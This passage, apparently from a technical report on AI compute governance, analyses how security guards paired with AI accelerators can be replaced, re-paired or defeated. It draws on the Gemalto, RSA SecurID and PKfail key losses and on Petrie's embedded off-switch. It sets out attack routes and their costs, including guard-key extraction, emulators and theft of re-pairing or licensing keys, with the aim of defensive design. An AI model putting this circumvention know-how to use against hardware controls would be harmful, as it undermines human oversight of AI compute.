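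Washington adopted a similar ban for products first made and sold after 1 January 2026, but the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* notes that manufacturers may still pair stand-alone biometric parts used for authentication. Texas leaves manufacturers more control. Its law took effect in September 2026 and lets them require remote authorisation before a part works, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). In *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker counts 13 states with repair laws of some kind and expects more of them to restrict parts pairing.

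Oregon's law would probably not affect accelerators in data centres. It covers products generally used for personal, family or household purposes, and excludes equipment that has never been offered for retail sale to consumers. A gaming graphics card that could also train AI models might fall within the law if a government required it to have a paired guard. Legislators would then need an exception like Washington's.

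A guard maker would have more trouble with the law's requirement that manufacturers give owners and qualified independent repairers the tools they give their authorised repairers. The definition of a tool includes a mechanism that "pairs" a new part. For a phone, this returns control to the buyer, but a guard maker that handed out a working re-pairing tool would be giving it to the adversary. It could instead distribute a tool that only sent requests to its own server, and refuse requests it did not trust. Texas's rule on remote authorisation would seem to allow this, but Oregon's requirement to provide tools without impeding access to them might not.

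### The key that approves a replacement

An accelerator cannot distinguish a broken guard from one that its owner has removed. Before it accepts a replacement, it needs an order from a party that it already trusts, called the re-pairing authority here. The order could take this form:

Sign(re-pairing key, accelerator's identity ‖ digest of the new guard's public key ‖ *n*)

The accelerator generates a new random number *n* for each replacement, so an old order cannot be reused. It checks the order's signature with a public key installed at the factory and then accepts only the new guard. The memory that holds the digest must allow at least one change. Four sets of fuses, for example, would permit three replacements.

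Anyone with the re-pairing key can name any device as the new guard. A thief with this key could create a key pair on a laptop, sign a re-pairing order for each accelerator, and run them all with emulators without opening any guard. Against such a thief, pairing would make the accelerators no safer than if they accepted every certified guard. Hiding the procedure in a secret test mode wouldn't help, because the password for that mode would give a thief the same power as the key.

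The authority could split its power among several organisations, as Petrie and Aarne propose for firmware updates, so that a thief would need several keys. It could also give each accelerator its own release code, store only the code's digest in the chip, and keep the codes in a vault. A leaked code would then release only one accelerator, but a thief who copied the whole vault could release them all. Requiring the old guard to sign its own release would avoid a central secret, but a broken guard may be unable to sign, and an owner who had extracted its key could sign for it.

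An owner might also deceive an honest authority. An owner who had extracted one guard's key could report that the guards of 500 accelerators had failed and ask to pair all 500 accelerators with that one guard. To prevent this, the authority would need to record every pairing and refuse to assign the same guard twice. It could also choose the replacement itself, send it in a sealed package, and require the owner to return the failed guard.

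A designer can avoid the re-pairing key by making the first pairing permanent, but the operator must then discard the whole board if the guard fails. Suppose that 0.5% of guards fail each year and that an accelerator with its board costs $30,000. An operator with 10,000 accelerators would lose 50 a year, worth $1.5 million. This may be cheaper than protecting a key that could release every accelerator the maker had sold. The discarded boards would still contain working accelerators, so someone would have to destroy them, as Aarne and Petrie propose for failed devices. Otherwise an owner could try to extract the keys from guards that had only partly failed.

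The maker could reduce this waste without creating a re-pairing key by building two guards for each accelerator, writing both digests into the fuses at the factory, and keeping the second guard in storage. At the same failure rate, about 2.5% of accelerators would need their spare within five years, and about six in 10,000 would lose both guards, even if the spares aged in storage as fast as guards in use. The maker would pay for twice as many guards, and an attacker who wanted to free a particular accelerator could try to extract the key from either of its two guards.

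| Method | What happens when a guard fails | What an attacker could steal |
|---|---|---|
| One-time fuses with a spare guard | The operator installs the spare, and discards the board if that fails too | The device key of either guard, which works with one accelerator |
| Authorised re-pairing | The authority signs an order for a new guard | The re-pairing key, which works with every accelerator |
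| Discarding the whole board | The operator loses a working accelerator | The device key of the one guard, which works with one accelerator |

### When the paired guard's own key is extracted

Pairing restricts where a stolen key works but does not make the key harder to steal. An owner who extracts the device key from an accelerator's guard can still run that accelerator with an emulator.

How well pairing deters an owner depends on how the guard's key can be extracted. If each guard required hours of laboratory work, as the Google Titan did, the owner would have to repeat that work for every accelerator. If a flaw let software alone recover the key, as BadFuse does on AMD's Milan chips, the owner could automate the attack and run it on every server.

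Pairing also means that a failed attempt to extract a guard's key can lose the owner an accelerator. Without pairing, an owner can ruin dozens of guards to get one key and still use the accelerators with other guards. With permanent pairing and no spare, a guard that erases its key during an attack leaves its accelerator useless. The owner would lose 19 accelerators for each one freed if one attempt in 20 succeeded, but only one for every nine freed if nine in ten succeeded. A generous repair policy would remove this deterrent, because the owner could report each ruined guard as a hardware failure and receive another to attack.

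Apple therefore protects the keys as well as pairing the chips. According to Apple, recent Enclaves contain circuits that stop the processor if its voltage or clock speed leaves the safe range, which could hinder an attack like the one on AMD's chips in 2021. Their encryption circuits are also designed to make it harder to work out a key from power consumption, and the paired storage chip can detect physical tampering. A guard would need similar protection, as would its accelerator if the two shared a symmetric key.

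## Provisioning secrets lost by Gemalto, RSA and firmware makers

Protecting a chip against tampering does not help if its maker loses the key. Intruders have targeted secrets held by Gemalto, which made SIM cards, and RSA, which made devices for logging in to company networks. Computer makers have also shipped products that relied on a test key whose secret half somebody posted online. None of these losses involved an attack on a finished device.

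### SIM keys copied in transit

A SIM card contains a secret symmetric key, and the phone company holds a copy. The phone uses the key to prove its identity to the network, and both sides derive the keys that encrypt their traffic from it. A card maker writes a different key into each card and sends the phone company a file listing the keys for the shipment. Gemalto, the largest card maker at the time, produced about 2 billion cards a year for some 450 phone companies.

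The Intercept (2015) reported that two intelligence agencies, Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency, had collected such files in bulk in 2010. It relied on secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. Agency staff searched the emails of people who worked for phone companies and card makers. According to the documents, many card makers sent key files by email or ordinary file transfer, with weak encryption or occasionally none. In one two-week trial, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys. The documents give figures for only three months, in which the agencies collected millions of keys.

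The documents also describe an intrusion into Gemalto itself. GCHQ planted malware on several of the company's computers, and one slide reads, "we believe we have their entire network".

Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the report. It accepted that the agencies had probably attacked it, and said it had detected two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010 but could not identify the culprits. It said these could not have led to a massive theft of keys because the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store keys. Gemalto also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali company whose customers accounted for 300,000 stolen keys.

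Outside experts doubted that Gemalto could know so much so soon. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, told The Intercept that nobody could complete a proper forensic investigation of such a complex network in that time. Gemalto's failure to find traces of a deeper intrusion is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. But the claim that GCHQ controlled the whole network rests on a boast on a slide. The interception of key files is better supported, because the documents give detailed counts and Gemalto agreed that the agencies had targeted keys in transit. GCHQ's automated method failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto confirmed that it was using its secure transfer system with those networks at the time.

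The thefts stayed secret for about five years. Nobody has published the total number of stolen keys or established how many came from Gemalto. The company announced no recall, although Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards. Gemalto argued that many of the affected cards were prepaid and stayed in use for only three to six months. A guard processor would stay in use for years, so its maker could not wait for stolen keys to go out of service.

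A guard maker would need a similar file if it used symmetric keys to pair guards with accelerators. At 32 bytes per key, the file for 100,000 accelerators would be 3.2 megabytes, small enough to send by email. A list of public-key digests would not need to be secret, but the accelerator factory would have to check who had signed it.

### Seeds for login tokens

RSA's SecurID token is a small device that displays a new login code about once a minute. The token computes each code from the time and a secret number called a seed, and the customer's login server uses the same seed to check the code. Anyone with the seed can therefore emulate the token in software, although they may also need the user's PIN to log in.

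On 17 March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about SecurID from its network. Its executive chairman told a US congressional committee that the company had discovered the attack while it was in progress (Coviello 2011, *Written Testimony*). RSA did not say that year exactly what the intruders took. Channel Insider reported in *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* that many security experts suspected they had copied token seeds. If so, RSA must have kept copies after it shipped the tokens. Schneier pointed out in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked* that customers could not upgrade the tokens, so they would have to replace them if the system was compromised.

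RSA did not offer general token replacements at first. On 2 June, 11 weeks after the disclosure, it confirmed that somebody had used the stolen information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. It then offered new tokens to customers focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks, as IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported. Coviello told the committee in October that the target had reported the attempt as unsuccessful, and that he knew of no other attack that had used the information.

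An analyst quoted in eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* estimated that replacing SecurID tokens would cost $1.30 each, or about $52 million in total, which implies about 40 million tokens. RSA's parent company, EMC, reported costs of $66.3 million for April to June alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* explains that this paid for monitoring customers' transactions as well as for new tokens. EMC held a reserve of $81.3 million and expected to be mostly finished by the end of the year, according to Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* (2011).

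The recovery therefore took most of a year, even though RSA found the intrusion quickly and its customers wanted new tokens. A customer could post a new token to each employee and tell the login server to reject the old one. Replacing a guard might mean discarding an accelerator and its board, assumed earlier to be worth $30,000 together. The accelerator itself would also have to reject the old guard, and its owner might prefer to keep a guard whose key had leaked.

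### A test key in finished computers

Most modern PCs and servers use Secure Boot to check that the software loading at startup is approved. Its top-level key is the Platform Key, a public key stored in the computer. Whoever has the matching secret key can change the lists of approved and blocked software.

American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies start-up firmware to computer makers. Its sample code included a test Platform Key with "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate's name. Computer makers were supposed to replace this key with their own, but some never did. In July 2024 Binarly, a firmware security company, disclosed the problem under the name PKfail. The secret half of one AMI test key had been in a public code repository since about the end of 2022, protected only by a four-character password.

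More than 200 models from companies including Acer, Dell and Supermicro used that key. Binarly later counted nearly 1,000 models with this or another test key, but that count does not measure how many machines were affected. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012, so makers had been shipping test keys for about 12 years before the disclosure. To fix this, each maker had to issue firmware with a new Platform Key, and each owner had to install it. An attacker also needed high-level control of the computer or physical access to it, and the owner of a guarded accelerator would always have physical access.

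AMI had shared the key with its customers for testing, so it became unsafe without anyone breaking into the company. A guard maker's engineers would also need a test root key during development. If the matching public key ended up in the read-only memory of finished accelerators, no update could remove it, and anyone who had worked with the secret test key could certify a false guard.

This mistake is easier to detect than a theft. The warning in the certificate's name was readable in every affected copy of the firmware. Inspectors could read the root public key from a sample of finished accelerators and compare it with the one the maker published at a witnessed ceremony.

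### Five lost keys and 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 accelerators, each with one guard, and their owners want to run all of them with emulators. Assume that once the owners have equipped a laboratory, extracting a key from a guard costs $5,000 in labour and ruined hardware. The $5,000 figure is illustrative and doesn't come from any source.

The table compares two of the designs considered for Apple-style pairing. In one, every accelerator trusts any guard certified under a root key and receives no revocation notices. In the other, each accelerator stores a digest of its own guard's public key. In the batch-key case, 1,000 guards share that public key.

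| Secret lost | Accelerators it opens if they trust a root | Accelerators it opens if each is paired | Extractions needed to free the whole paired fleet (assumed cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard's key | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 ($500 million) |
| A batch key shared by 1,000 guards | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 ($500,000) |
| One factory's certificate-signing key | 100,000 | None | 100,000 ($500 million) |
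| The root key | 100,000 | None | 100,000 ($500 million) |
| The re-pairing key | Does not exist in this design | 100,000 | None |

With a trusted root, one $5,000 extraction is enough to free the fleet, so stealing the root key gives a thief little more. Losing the root key is still worse, because its holder can create new signing keys after the maker revokes the old ones. With perfect pairing, a certificate cannot change the stored digest, so neither the factory key nor the root key opens an accelerator unless it also signs pairing orders or the accelerator's firmware.

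If each extraction took ten hours, as the attack on Google's Titan security key did, extracting 100,000 keys would take almost 14 months with 100 sets of equipment running day and night. The $500 million cost of extraction would add about 17% to the price of a $3 billion fleet. A state might accept that increase, though a company would notice it.

Two recent designs account for attackers with that much money. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) considers a covert project with $1 billion to spend. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories from states, allows for operations costing up to $1 billion.

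The re-pairing key offers a much cheaper way in. Let *N* be the number of accelerators, *c* the cost of extracting one guard's key, and *S* the cost of stealing the re-pairing key. Owners will choose the cheaper method, so the cost of freeing the fleet is

min(*N* × *c*, *S*)

If an insider would copy the re-pairing key for $5 million, again a figure chosen only for the example, the owners would pay $50 per accelerator instead of $5,000. If the guard's designers doubled the cost of extraction, *N* × *c* would rise to $1 billion, but the owners would still pay $5 million. The price of the theft also does not increase with the number of accelerators, so the key becomes a better target as the maker sells more accelerators.

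Pairing therefore gives its full protection only if stealing the re-pairing key costs at least as much as extracting every guard's key. In this example, the maker would have to protect the re-pairing key against a $500 million effort.

### Keys made in the guard, and limits on signing

If each guard generates its own key, as the GC200 and newer Android phones do, the maker has no file of device secrets to lose, but it could still lose its signing keys.

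This defence depends on good random numbers. If a faulty generator could produce only 2³² different keys, about 4.3 billion, a computer that tried 100,000 keys a second would find any guard's key within 12 hours. The maker could look for this fault by checking for duplicate public keys, which would have about a 69% chance of appearing among 100,000 guards. A deliberately weakened generator might avoid duplicates, for instance by mixing in the guard's serial number, so testers would also have to inspect the design.

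A maker can keep its signing keys in hardware security modules, protected devices that sign messages without releasing the keys. An intruder who takes over the factory's computers can't copy the keys but may be able to request signatures. If accelerators trust any guard certified under a root key, the intruder needs only one certificate for a false guard, whose secret key can then be copied into every emulator. A daily limit on the number of certificates a module signs would not prevent this.

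A limit would work much better for re-pairing orders, because each order names one accelerator and includes that accelerator's fresh random number. At the 0.5% failure rate assumed earlier, the fleet needs about 500 replacements a year, or one to two a day. A limit of ten signed orders a day would leave room for busy periods, and an intruder who used all ten every day would need more than 27 years to free 100,000 accelerators. The signing module itself would have to enforce the limit, because an intruder could switch off a limit in the computer that sends it requests.

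Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of an authorisation key in different places, because destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. But each complete copy gives a thief another target. If five sites each hold a copy, and each independently has a 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 4.9%.

### Several signers and a public log

Requiring signatures from several parties can protect against both theft and loss. Suppose five organisations hold separate keys, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen during the fleet's life. If any one key can authorise a new pair, the chance of a successful theft is about 23%. If authorisation requires three of the five keys, the chance falls to about 0.12%, and the organisations can lose two keys in accidents and still approve replacements. Requiring all five would make a successful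 theft even less likely, but one destroyed key would end replacements for every accelerator.

The keys are independent only if they do not share a weakness. Five organisations that bought the same model of security module could all lose their keys to one flaw. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different suppliers on connections between sites, following a rule of the US National Security Agency. Signers could likewise buy their modules from different suppliers. The signers should also be in different countries, because a government that could compel three companies within its territory would not need to steal keys. This concern is more than theoretical, since the alleged thieves in the Gemalto case were state agencies.

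The accelerator has to check the signatures itself. If the five organisations send their approval to a server that signs the order with one key, a thief needs only that key. The organisations could instead use a threshold signature, in which each contributes a share and the result is one ordinary signature. The accelerator would then need fewer circuits, and no computer would ever hold the complete key.

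The rule for counting signatures needs protection too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an approved update could change the rules for accepting later updates. Thieves who obtained enough keys could therefore install a rule requiring only their own signature. The original parties could not reverse this, so a designer might require all of them to approve any change to the signature rule.

Several signers can all approve the same false request unless each counts the factory's output independently. A public log of certificates makes surplus ones easier to find. The maker adds every certificate to a list that outsiders can copy, and the log's operators regularly sign a short digest of the whole list. Web browsers use such logs to expose false website certificates. FlexHEG's published device tables would play a similar role for guards.

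Like the register of guards described earlier, the log restricts a thief only if accelerators require proof that a certificate is in it. A thief with the factory's signing key could still create a false guard, but would have to publish its certificate in the log. Somebody would then have to notice the certificate, and the maker would have to revoke it before the owner got much use from the false guard.

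A seven-day waiting period would give the maker time to object to a re-pairing order it did not recognise. The log's operators could publish each order at once but issue the proof only seven days later, and the accelerator would accept no order without that proof. Stealing the re-pairing key would then no longer be enough. At 500 guard failures a year, the wait would leave about ten of the 100,000 accelerators idle at any time.

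A thief might also steal the log's signing key and give accelerators a private version of the list. On the web, outsiders can detect this by comparing the digests that different computers receive, but an accelerator can't, because it receives only what its owner passes on. It could require several independent organisations to sign each digest, but that again raises the problem of choosing signers who are unlikely to fail together.

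### A new key for each factory and quarter

Suppose four factories make the 100,000 guards over two years, and each factory switches to a new certificate-signing key every three months. That makes 32 keys, each certifying 3,125 guards. If a thief steals one, the maker can revoke it without affecting the other 96,875 guards. If a single key had certified them all, revoking it would affect the whole fleet.

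Dividing the keys limits the thief only if each accelerator records which of the 32 keys certified its guard and rejects the others. If every accelerator accepts certificates from all four factories, the thief can free all 100,000 with one key. With the restriction, one key would free only 3,125 accelerators, and the thief would need all 32 keys to free the fleet.

The maker can also destroy each signing key at the end of its three months, because checkers need only the public key to verify existing certificates. A later intruder then couldn't steal signing keys from earlier periods. But a maker that issues short-lived certificates, as Google does for phones, must keep a signing key available to renew them. A re-pairing key must also last as long as owners may need replacement guards. Requiring several signers and limiting signing would help most with these long-lived keys.

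None of these divisions would have prevented PKfail if the makers had still shipped the same test key from every factory. Inspectors would need to check that the keys in finished products differed as intended.

### An off-switch that stores only public keys

Petrie's embedded off-switch replaces the separate guard with thousands of small security blocks in the accelerator itself. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work and keeps an allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on and increases only when the block receives a valid licence. Each operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

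To renew the allowance, a block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. In this main version, the chip contains no secret for an owner to extract, and there is no guard to counterfeit or clone. An owner who edited the circuits would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

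An owner with the authoriser's secret key could avoid all that work. One ordinary processor core could sign licences for 10,000 blocks in about a second, so a small computer beside each rack could issue licences in the authoriser's place. Petrie acknowledges that a stolen key would completely bypass the off-switch. He recommends hardware security modules, signatures from several parties, and different keys for different batches of chips.

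The licensing key is harder to isolate than a root key, because a guard maker can leave its root key in a vault for years, but the authoriser has to issue licences constantly. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, or 2 billion signatures a day. Limiting the number of signatures would help little, because an intruder could hide requests for 100,000 extra chips among so many legitimate ones. The authoriser could instead check each request against a register of chips and their owners, but the blocks' random numbers would not show which chip they came from.

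Recovery from a theft would also be difficult. Petrie wants the public keys fixed in the circuits to prevent accidental or intentional misconfiguration. This would stop an owner from replacing a key, but the authoriser could not replace it either, and a test key left in by mistake would stay for the life of the chip. Using separate keys for each batch would require changing at least one of the masks used to print the chip, unless the designer built in several keys and used fuses to select one.

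Petrie also describes blocks that share a secret with the authoriser, to protect against a future attack on public-key cryptography. The authoriser would then need a database of secrets like the one RSA's customers feared it had lost. If each of 100,000 chips contained 1,000 such blocks with 256-bit keys, the database would hold 3.2 gigabytes of secrets, which would fit on a memory stick.

Stealing that database would not free the chips if other blocks still required public-key licences, because every kind of block controls something essential and the owner would need both secrets. In the paired-guard design, an owner would need only one secret, either the guard's device key or the re-pairing key. As in the off-switch, the accelerator could require a second approval for a re-pairing order, using a different kind of cryptography and coming from an organisation that did not hold the first key.
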